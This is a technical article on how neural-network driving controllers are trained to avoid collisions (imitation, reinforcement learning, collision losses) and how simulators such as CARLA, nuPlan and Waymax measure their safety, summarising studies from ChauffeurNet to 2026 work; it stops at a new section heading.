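# Collision avoidance in learned driving controllers: how they are trained and how their safety is checked

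## How a neural network drives a car among other vehicles

A learned driving controller is a computer system in which a neural network chooses how a car steers, brakes and accelerates. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples or trials. Some controllers drive only simulated cars, and others drive real cars on public roads. Above all, a controller must avoid hitting other vehicles. The evidence on whether it does so ranges from nine-second simulated traffic scenes to the crash records of fleets that run with nobody in the driver's seat.

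Neural networks have steered vehicles since the late 1980s, when ALVINN turned images of the road into steering commands. Most engineers instead built a chain of separate programs, in which perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control works the pedals and steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned components have since spread through this chain, so that the label "end-to-end" now covers systems with very different internal designs. In all of them, the policy is the function that turns a car's observations into a driving action or a short planned path. The controller is the policy plus whatever carries out its output.

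### One tenth of a second

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a small policy that chooses an action ten times a second based on a list of 1,124 numbers. A few give the car's own speed, width and length and the location of its destination. Up to 31 blocks of seven numbers describe the nearest other road users within 50 m, each as a rectangular box with a position, size, heading and speed. The rest describe up to 128 short pieces of lane, painted line and road edge. The list has no entry for brake lights, indicators or traffic signals, so the policy can infer another driver's intentions only from the movement of that driver's box.

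The network outputs a small movement for the next 0.1 seconds, consisting of a distance forward, a shift sideways and a turn. The simulator then caps braking and acceleration at 8 m/s², roughly the braking in an emergency stop on dry asphalt, so speed can change by at most 0.8 m/s per step. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) would cover 1.5 m in one step without braking, and it still covers 1.42 m with the hardest permitted braking. Avoiding a crash therefore takes a run of consistent decisions, often twenty or more. The simulator then moves the other vehicles and compiles a new list, and the cycle repeats.

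Other simulators move the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats it as a vehicle with one front and one rear wheel. The policy supplies an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* (one divided by the radius of the turn). Over a time step Δt the speed *v*, heading *θ* and position *x*, *y* then change like this:

$$v \leftarrow v + a\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t,\qquad x \leftarrow x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t,\qquad y \leftarrow y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t$$

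On a bend of 50 m radius, a car at 15 m/s turns by 1.7° in a tenth of a second. The model leaves out tyres, so its equations allow a car to take a hairpin at motorway speed. The simulator therefore needs extra limits, and a swerve that avoids a simulated collision may be impossible for a real car.

Driving policies differ in their inputs and outputs. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, represented the scene as a stack of top-down images, with vehicles as boxes and separate layers for the map, traffic lights, speed limit and route. Their network produced a series of future positions, and a separate program converted that path into steering and braking, since different vehicles need different commands to follow the same path. Many newer policies take camera images directly. When a test gives a policy ready-made boxes instead, the input includes vehicles that cameras might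 have missed, so the collision rate leaves out crashes that begin with a failure to detect.

### One learned car or many

A robotaxi in a city shares the road with human drivers. Its learned policy controls only that one vehicle and has to handle whatever the people around it do.

In other projects, many cars run a shared policy, meaning that each car runs the same network separately and acts on its own observations. The cars don't exchange plans, so when two of them meet at a narrow gap, they can settle which goes first only through their movements. In Cornelisse and colleagues' training scenes, one network drives all the road users, up to 32 per scene, in this way.

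A central network receives the positions of all the cars and issues a command to each. It can slow one car to open a gap when another needs it. But it needs a radio link that never drops out, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car has ten possible actions, five cars have 100,000 joint actions and ten cars have ten billion. The network also cannot command the human drivers in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road.

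Researchers often train a policy by having it control many simulated cars at once, then test it in a single car among recorded human drivers. A policy that rarely collides in training may still collide often in this test.

### Loss, imitation, reward and reinforcement

A loss is a number that training makes as small as possible. The program repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out how a slight change in each parameter would alter it, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. A simple loss for driving is the distance between the path the network planned and the path a human drove. The choice of loss determines which mistakes training penalises. This simple loss penalises a plan half a metre too far to the left equally whether that half-metre is empty road or occupied by a lorry.

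Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at moment *t*, $a_t$ is what the human did, and $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Driving datasets often record positions and not pedal movements. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, therefore solved for the steering and acceleration that would have carried the car from each recorded position to the next. The recordings also lack crashes. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continual driving, without one real collision, so nothing in a plain imitation loss marked hitting a car as worse than any other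 departure from the human's path.

A reward is a number that scores what happens while driving, and training adjusts the network to make the total as large as possible. Cornelisse and colleagues gave +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Lu and colleagues used a graded collision reward, min(*d* − 1, 0), where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. It is zero at a metre or more, −0.6 at 40 cm and −1 at contact, so it penalises near misses, which a fixed collision penalty does not. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no effect on training. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

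Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy drives, and the training program then makes the actions that led to a high total reward more probable. The total is usually a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is slightly below one. With *γ* = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, which favours policies that hurry. The policy crashes a great many times during training, so training happens in simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues ran 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, using self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy also control the other road users.

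### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned policy driving at 15 m/s holds a heading one degree too far to the left. After one second the car is 26 cm off its line, and after three seconds almost 80 cm. Human drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain few observations from that position and few examples of how to steer back. The policy's next output is less reliable there, so the car drifts further and its observations resemble the training data less and less, a problem researchers call covariate shift.

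A network that receives the car's past positions can fail in a related way. In recordings, a car near a stop sign is usually already slowing. Bansal and colleagues warn that the network may extrapolate from the past positions, and so learn to brake because the car was already braking rather than because of the sign. When the network drives alone, no human starts the braking, so the car never stops. To counter this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples.

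An open-loop test can miss both failures. It compares the policy's output with a recording of a human driver at each moment, and the next observation comes from the recording regardless of what the policy chose. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives a real or simulated car, so its actions determine what it observes next.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the three simulators that recur in this research. The simulator, also called CARLA, is open source and uses artificial streets and vehicles to supply images and other sensor data to the car under test. The current version draws its scenes with the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8 and can connect to a complete driving system in closed loop.

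nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*, combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator that starts from those recordings. The policy returns a path, and a tracking program with a bicycle model turns the path into motion.

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator that starts from nine-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The simulator represents road users as boxes, produces no camera images, and runs fast enough on graphics processors for large-scale training.

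Planners rank differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored planners in both tests on a scale from 0 to 1. UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop. A hand-written planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan.

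Newer planners still show this gap between matching human actions and driving safely. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 30 hours of human driving, and on unseen recordings about 95% of its outputs were close to the human's action. When the policy drove among recorded traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 67% of scenarios.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released camera-based models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded moment, four of them succeeded on 86–95% of turns. In closed loop, the six passed 36% of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule, while the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it drove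 on from its own. Turning the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This evidence is only indirectly about collision avoidance, because only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. The most frequent failure was leaving the road, often by hitting something beside it, and this ended 38–48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator.

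A policy improves when it is trained on its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on recordings raised this to 51%. In a further stage, the model drove and the training program supplied the correct path from wherever it ended up, which raised the pass rate to 76%. Learned paths can also have faults other than drift in closed loop. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists stalling, movement towards a predicted conflict and abrupt braking among them.

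### What drives the other cars

A simulator has to control the vehicles around the tested car. In log replay, these vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues chose this method because the movements all come from human drivers, but the replayed vehicles do not react to the tested car. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may hit the car. The mismatch between the tested car and the replayed traffic grows with time, so Lu and colleagues kept their scenes to ten seconds.

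The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for following the car ahead, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets each car's acceleration to

$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would drive at on an empty road, *s* the gap ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway *T*, and a term that grows with the closing speed. The maximum acceleration is *a*, and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. When the real gap falls well below the desired one, the last term in the bracket dominates and the car brakes.

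Vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) react only to what is directly ahead, and only by changing speed. In nuPlan they keep to the lane centre, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found IDM traffic less varied than recorded traffic and uncooperative at junctions. The planner they tested hit other vehicles more often among IDM cars (2.33%) than among replayed ones (1.53%).

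Simulated traffic can also yield too readily. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The policy collided in 6.50% of episodes with IDM traffic and in 25.15% with cars replayed from driving logs. Replayed cars don't brake in response to the learned car, which explains part of the increase, but a policy trained among replayed cars collided in only 8.67% of the same episodes. Fu and colleagues think that IDM cars stop so readily for the learned car that it has little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

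Copies of the policy can react in every direction, including sideways, but they don't reproduce human driving. They can develop conventions that work only among themselves. One policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data collided in 1.0% of scenarios when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers. Researchers have also trained networks on recorded driving to simulate traffic. The version by Peng and colleagues came closer than IDM to the variety of real driving, but it controls only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the rest follow their recorded paths.

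### Counting collisions

Most of these simulators count a collision if the boxes representing two road users overlap, as seen from above. Boxes from recordings contain errors, so some overlap even though the road users never touched. When Fu and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives, about 0.6% of episodes contained a "collision", so a policy's collision rate close to that figure may be mostly noise.

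An at-fault collision is one that a stated rule attributes to the tested car. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute a collision to the tested car if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the car is moving towards that vehicle. This excludes collisions in which a replayed vehicle hits the car from behind, and for one policy it lowered the collision rate from 2.0% of scenarios to 0.7%. The rule also excuses the car when it is hit from behind after cutting in sharply or braking for no reason. Rules differ between studies, so an at-fault rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

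Collision rates are also reported in different units. Simulation studies mostly use the percentage of scenarios with a collision, CARLA's public leaderboard uses infractions per kilometre, and statistics on real fleets use crashes per million miles. If a nine-second scenario covers 90 m, a rate of 0.7% equals one collision every 13 km, or about 125,000 per million miles, which is far above any human driver's rate. Some of these collisions occur because the simulated traffic does not react or because bounding boxes overlap by mistake. Rates per scenario can be used to rank policies under identical conditions, but not to predict crashes on a road.

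Some benchmarks fold collisions into a composite score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty,

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts the infractions of each type and $c_j$ is the weight of that type, 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes the route scores 59 out of 100 with one vehicle collision and 22 with five. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplied the score by 0.6 for every vehicle collision, which gives 60 and 8, so results from the two versions are not comparable. nuPlan is stricter: an at-fault collision multiplies the scenario's score by 0.5 or by zero.

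### Time to collision

Researchers also measure how close a car came to a collision using time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind one travelling at 5 m/s, closes at 10 m/s, so its time to collision is 3 seconds. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it matches the other car's speed in 2 seconds, while the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m, leaving 20 m. The car could therefore hold its speed for two more seconds before braking, which is twenty decisions for a policy that acts ten times a second. The gap would then be 10 m and the time to collision one second, and braking at 5 m/s² would bring the closing speed to zero just as the bumpers met. If the car waited any longer, it would have to brake harder or swerve to avoid a crash.

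nuPlan gives adequate time to collision the same weight as progress along the route. The measure assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, and this makes it blind to tailgating: a car two metres behind another, with both at 30 m/s, has an infinite time to collision until the one in front brakes.

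## Experiments on recorded driving: adding collision penalties to imitation

Imitation alone does not specifically train a policy to avoid crashes, because the recordings contain hardly any. Researchers have tried two remedies. The first adds a collision loss, a term that grows when the planned path overlaps another vehicle. The second has the policy drive in simulation and trains it on both the recordings and a negative reward for collisions. Most of the experiments test the policy in log replay, where the other vehicles cannot react to it.

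### A loss for overlapping another vehicle

In 2018 Bansal and colleagues built a collision loss into ChauffeurNet, a research planner at Waymo. For ten future moments, 0.2 seconds apart, the network predicts which part of the road its own car will cover. It uses a grid of 400 by 400 cells, each 20 cm wide, and gives every cell a probability. The recording supplies a second grid, with a 1 in each cell that another road user covered at that moment and a 0 everywhere else. The loss multiplies the two grids cell by cell and takes the average:

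$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} p_k(c)\,q_k(c)$$

Here *N* is the number of cells, $p_k(c)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers cell *c* at moment *k*, and $q_k(c)$ is 1 if the car covers that cell at that moment in the recording and 0 otherwise.

If another car covers two cells of a 4 by 4 grid and the network gives each of those cells a probability of 0.8, the products add up to 1.6 and the loss is 1.6/16 = 0.1. The other fourteen cells add nothing, however high their probabilities. Training that lowers the two probabilities to 0.1 moves the predicted car out of the occupied cells and reduces the loss to 0.2/16 = 0.0125. The formula does not include speed, so a collision at walking pace gets the same penalty as one at 100 km/h. A plan that misses the other car by a single cell gets no penalty.

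With real recordings alone, this loss soon stops having any effect, because the human never hit anything and the overlap is almost zero once the network predicts similar paths. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, changed the car's heading there by up to 60°, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point. They discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that ran into other vehicles or off the road. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve for no reason.

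When an altered path runs through a parked car, the imitation loss trains the network to follow that path while the collision loss penalizes it for doing so. To weaken this conflict, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, a method they call imitation dropout. The updates from those examples then depended on the collision loss and similar terms, such as one for leaving the road.

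### Five models and a parked car

Bansal and colleagues trained five models for an ablation, an experiment that repeats a test with one component added or removed. The first model used plain imitation, the second added the altered paths, and the third also added the collision and road losses. The last two kept all of this but weakened imitation, one by halving the weight of the imitation losses and the other by using imitation dropout.

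All five models handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. They differed when the researchers parked a car at the side of a two-way street and varied the location and the starting speed to create 20 variations. Four of the models hit the parked car about half the time, while the model with imitation dropout hit it in two variations (10%). Some variations began so fast and so close to the car that perhaps no driver could have steered around it, so the 10% partly reflects the difficulty of the test.

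The collision loss made little difference by itself. A model trained with altered paths, a collision loss and full-strength imitation still hit the parked car about as often as plain imitation did. Results improved only when training left out the imitation losses for half the examples. Twenty runs per model were too few to detect a small benefit.

The models ranked differently when there was a slower car ahead. In the two variations with the largest speed difference, the model with half-weight imitation did better than the dropout model, which tried to drive around the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. In another test, the controlled car started off-centre and at an angle to its lane. Plain imitation never recovered, while both models with weakened imitation always did.

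Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. The plain imitation model planned positions closer to the human's than the dropout model did, although it drove much worse. A developer choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked the plain imitation model, which hit parked cars. The dropout model later drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

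### Circles instead of cells

Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, replaced the grid with geometry. They covered each vehicle with three circles and compared every circle on the learned car with every circle on the other vehicle. For two circles with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \begin{cases}1-\dfrac{d}{r_1+r_2} & \text{if } d \le r_1+r_2\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

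The loss takes the largest overlap for each pair of vehicles and adds up the results over time. Two circles of radius 1 m with centres 1.5 m apart have an overlap of 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Each additional 10 cm between the centres lowers the loss by 0.05 until the circles no longer touch.

Scheel and colleagues trained a policy on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto. During training, the policy drove in a differentiable simulator, so the training program could trace an error back to steering decisions several steps earlier. They compared it with plain cloning and with their own version of ChauffeurNet, which had the altered paths but no collision loss. The table gives each method's failures per 1,000 miles of log replay after training on imitation alone.

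| Training | Front collisions | Side collisions | Rear collisions | More than 2 m off the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 79 | 395 | 997 | 1,618 |
| Cloning with altered paths | 16 | 56 | 411 | 82 |
| Driving in the simulator | 15 | 46 | 101 | 97 |

Training on altered paths, without any collision penalty, removed about four fifths of the front collisions and an even larger share of the side collisions. Many of the cloned policy's crashes therefore came from drift, and a policy that can return to its lane avoids them without needing any information about other cars. Rear collisions are harder to interpret because a replayed car cannot brake to avoid the tested car. Scheel and colleagues still count them, since the tested car causes some of them. In one of their examples, the tested car stopped abruptly just after a turn and the car behind ran into it.

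In a separate experiment with a less favourable training setting, the researchers added the collision loss and varied its weight. A weight of 1,000 cut collisions by just under two thirds for all three methods they tested. For cloning with altered paths, collisions fell from 772 to 264 per 1,000 miles. The cars also drove more harshly, with accelerations above 3 m/s² becoming about 43% more frequent for cloning with altered paths. Developers also have to tune the weight, since raising it to 10,000 brought the same method's collisions back up to 568 per 1,000 miles.

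### When one network plans for several cars

ChauffeurNet's loss treats the other vehicles as fixed, because the recording determines where they are. If one network plans the paths of all the cars at a junction, training can move both cars in a conflict. Zhu, Khan and Cremers (2023), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction at Intersections using State and Intention Information*, used a loss for each pair of vehicles *i* and *j*:

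$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda - \min_t \lVert S_i^t - S_j^t\rVert\right)$$

$S_i^t$ is the planned position of vehicle *i* at time *t*, and *λ* is a safety distance. For each pair of vehicles, the loss is the amount by which the smallest distance between their planned positions at the same time falls below *λ*. If *λ* is 5 m and the closest approach is 3 m, the loss is 2. The total covers every pair, so eight cars contribute 28 terms. Unlike the overlap losses, this one penalises plans that bring cars close together without contact. But it measures distances between single points, so a *λ* large enough to separate two cars driving one behind the other also penalises cars that pass safely in neighbouring lanes.

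The network receives each vehicle's position, heading and intended direction, and combines information from all of them before it plans. Zhu and colleagues trained it on traffic from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, then used it to drive the cars through a CARLA junction without traffic lights. They also tried training examples that start away from the normal path, similar to ChauffeurNet's altered paths. The table shows the distance driven per collision between vehicles, in the simulator's units of length.

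| | Without collision loss | With collision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without off-path examples | 722 | 925 |
| With off-path examples | 754 | 3,915 |

The collision loss increased the distance by 28% without the off-path examples and more than fivefold with them. The off-path examples alone had almost no effect on collisions between vehicles. As in ChauffeurNet, the collision loss worked much better when training included positions the original drivers never reached.

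Another version of the network planned for each car without information about the others, and reached only 169 units per collision. Most of its crashes happened before the junction. Cars on the minor road were usually stationary in the training data, so the network learned to keep them stationary, and the cars behind drove into them.

The network was also tested on drone recordings of two German junctions, where it only predicted paths. The collision loss lowered the collision rate from 0.101 to 0.075 at the first junction and from 0.112 to 0.072 at the second. At the second junction, it also made the predicted positions slightly less accurate on average.

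### Imitation plus a reward

A collision loss needs a formula that links the planned path directly to the overlap. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that reports what happened. In 2022 Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, combined it with imitation in a method they call BC-SAC. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid o)\right]$$

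The first term is the expected discounted reward when the policy drives. The second is the average log-probability the policy gives to the human's actions *a* in the recordings *D*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward dominates in rare ones, where the recordings offer little guidance. In practice, Lu and colleagues alternated between the terms, with eight updates on the reward for each update on the recordings.

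The collision reward is min(*d* − 1, 0), where *d* is the gap in metres, so a gap of 0.4 m gives −0.6. The reward is 0 for every gap of at least one metre, so the controller learns how much more room to leave from imitation. A second term treats the distance to the road edge the same way. This graded reward led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

Lu and colleagues had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, most of them uneventful. To find the difficult scenes, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or a near miss if it drove the scene in simulation. They used its predictions to rank the scenes and trained on the hardest 10%. Training plain cloning on these scenes, without any reward, cut its failure rate on the hardest 1% of test scenes from 9.74% to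 5.79%.

The table compares four methods, all trained on the hardest 10%. A failure means the car collided or left the road. Closed-loop imitation (here, MGAIL) lets the policy drive during training and rewards it for driving that resembles the recordings.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
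| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation, and it covered about a tenth less distance. Some of its safety may come from driving a shorter distance in the same ten seconds. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large increase in failures.

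Log replay, by contrast, can make BC-SAC look worse than it is, because replayed vehicles do not react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by type. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had departed from the recorded driver's movements. Real drivers would have avoided some of these crashes by braking. BC-SAC had half as many sideswipes as imitation (8 against 16) but about as many collisions in which it drove into another vehicle (7 against 8). It also caused 7 collisions by encroaching on another lane, while the imitation sample had none. The reward had no term for traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only from the recordings.

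Imitation can also fail because the human and the car perceive different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car in fog that copies drivers recorded in clear weather. It reproduces their speed but can't see what they saw, and the recordings contain no examples of slowing down and proceeding cautiously in fog. When the view of a simulated car in Waymax was restricted or blurred, behavioural cloning performed poorly. Adding a penalty of −1 for each time step in collision and another −1 for each step off the road reduced the problem, because the policy could lower its penalties by departing from the human's behaviour. Later work also combines imitation with penalties in self-play, using human recordings to keep the policy's driving style recognisable.

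### Cameras make practice expensive

BC-SAC took a list of vehicles and lanes as input. A policy that drives from camera images instead needs a new set of images for every simulated step, and reinforcement learning can take billions of steps. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) needed nearly nine minutes on eight data-centre graphics processors to collect 32 scenes of 20 seconds each. At that speed, 2 billion steps would take about five years.

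They trained a separate teacher so that the camera-based student could benefit from collision penalties without having to crash millions of times itself. The teacher takes boxes and map lines as input rather than images. It was trained by reinforcement learning over 2 billion steps, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. A penalty does not end the episode, so the teacher also learns to recover. The student then drives in AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator that renders reconstructions of real recorded scenes. At each position the student reaches, the teacher drives on for a few simulated seconds, and its path becomes the student's training target.

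AlpaSim gives a scene zero points for an at-fault collision, for leaving the road, or for straying four metres from the recorded route, and otherwise scores progress. On 441 unseen scenes, the method raised the average score of a model called TransFuser from 26.5 to 41.8 out of 100, and that of a second model, VaVAM, from 3.9 to 37.1. Further cloning on the same training scenes gave TransFuser 12.8 and VaVAM 25.2. Further cloning also brought both models' plans closest to the human's path despite these lower scores, so the open-loop test was misleading in 2026, as it had been in 2018.

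The higher scores did not always mean fewer collisions. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4% for TransFuser and fell from 18.6% to 13.5% for VaVAM. Da Col and colleagues point out that the retrained TransFuser drove further before its scenes ended, and that its distance per collision was about the same as before. Its score rose because it left the road less often. Even after retraining, it collided or left the road once every 430 m.

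The software that turns a plan into steering also affected the score. VaVAM has no measurement of its own speed, and on fast roads it often planned positions that would have required impossible braking. The default tracking program responded by swerving violently. When the researchers put a combined limit on braking and cornering forces, VaVAM's score after training rose from 37.1 to 50.6, with no change to the network.

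*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy fewer choices so that it learns more from each trial. A language model looks at the camera images and picks one of seven speed commands and one of six path commands. A second version of the same model, with a small set of its own parameters, turns the commands into a path. After imitation training, reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of commands. The reward in CARLA is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a penalty event, which ends the run.

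The share of test routes completed rose from 49.3% after imitation to 55.1% after reinforcement learning, but little of that gain came from the collision penalty. In an ablation that penalized only collisions, the model completed 50.7% of the 220 routes, about three more routes than after imitation alone. It became better at overtaking and worse at merging. Most of the gain appeared after Fu and colleagues also added penalties for running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs.

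Reinforcement learning could also undo what the policy had learned by imitation. The share of completed routes fell to 46.7% without a term that kept the command probabilities close to those of the imitation model. Two passes over the collected driving gave the best result, and further passes lowered the share to 45.1%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the policy adapting to its recent trials and forgetting skills it had learned from the recordings.

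Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, blame such losses on training one network for two goals. Their system, PaIR-Drive, uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and has a separate branch for each goal. One branch learns to imitate the human driver. The other starts from the human's path, generates variations such as braking or moving left, and learns from their simulated scores which are better. On the road there is no human path, so the second branch starts from the imitation branch's path and improves it. Another network picks the final plan.

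On the NAVSIM benchmark, TransFuser's no-collision score was 97.7 out of 100 with imitation alone, 98.0 after ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and 99.1 with PaIR-Drive. The comfort score fell from 100 to 93.1. NAVSIM is an open-loop test, so it leaves out collisions that follow from the policy's own earlier mistakes. Lian and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from choosing among plans. When the selecting network only ranked plans from another imitation model, it accounted for about a third of the improvement in the overall score.

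### openpilot learns to turn

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the driving model in openpilot, open-source driver assistance software already used on real roads. Under human supervision, openpilot keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, but it cannot turn at junctions. The researchers left the model's image-processing part unchanged and retrained about 5% of its parameters in the AlpaSim simulator. When the policy strayed from the route, a teacher program with access to the map supplied a path back. The resulting model came third in Nvidia's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge.

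The training included a collision loss, max(0, 0.3 − *d*), where *d* is the clearance in metres between the car's planned outline and a road edge or another road user. A clearance of 10 cm gives a loss of 0.2, and 30 cm or more gives zero. The loss can only shift the path sideways. If it could also shorten the path, the network might learn to reduce the loss by driving very slowly.

The original openpilot scored zero on 247 of 433 test scenes. That number fell to 91 after training on recordings and to 35 after training on the policy's own driving. Most of the drop from 91 to 35 came from steering. Scenes that ended off the road or off the route fell from 56 to 16, and side contacts and unclassified failures fell from 20 to 4, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. Gao and colleagues gave the policy no training target that would slow it down. Instead, a fixed rule limited its speed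 based on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without that limit, front collisions rose from 15 to 76. The rule is one of several kinds of layers that correct a planner while it drives.

An ablation like this one can identify a cause because it changes one component and keeps the scenes, the simulator and the rest of the system the same. A difference larger than the normal variation between training runs must then come from that component. Gao and colleagues measured this variation and, with three runs, treated score differences below 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 as unresolved. Many ablations in this field use only one run per variant, so a gain of one or two points may be chance.

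An ablation shows how much a component matters only in the system tested. When Gao and colleagues removed the clearance loss from part of the final training, the score changed by 0.007, which is within the noise. In an earlier version without the teacher's paths, extra examples supervised only by such penalties had raised the score by 0.111, and most of that gain disappeared when the researchers switched off the clearance loss. An ablation also doesn't give a crash rate for real roads. The speed limit prevented 61 front collisions in tests with replayed cars, but the number could be quite different with drivers who brake and swerve.

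Over three training runs, the final model still had 44 at-fault front collisions. Half of them happened in turns, although turns made up less than a fifth of the scenes. In left turns it mostly hit crossing or oncoming traffic (9 of 10 collisions), and in right turns it often hit standing vehicles (7 of 12). Another 12 collisions happened at stops or when the car set off from a stop line, 8 of them with crossing traffic.

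In 31 of the 35 collisions for which Gao and colleagues could compare the timing, the policy was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. A human who waits for a gap enters the junction after the crossing car has passed, but a policy that arrives two seconds earlier collides with that car in the middle of the junction. The training may have encouraged the policy to arrive early, because the teacher sped it up whenever it lagged with nothing to yield to, and the speed rule had a lower limit. No ablation removed either feature by itself.

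Gao and colleagues tried the obvious correction, making an earlier version of the policy stop and wait exactly as long as the human did, but it brought no measurable improvement. Some cars stopped on time but set off slightly late, and the replayed cars behind drove into them.

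## Experiments in self-play: one network driving every car

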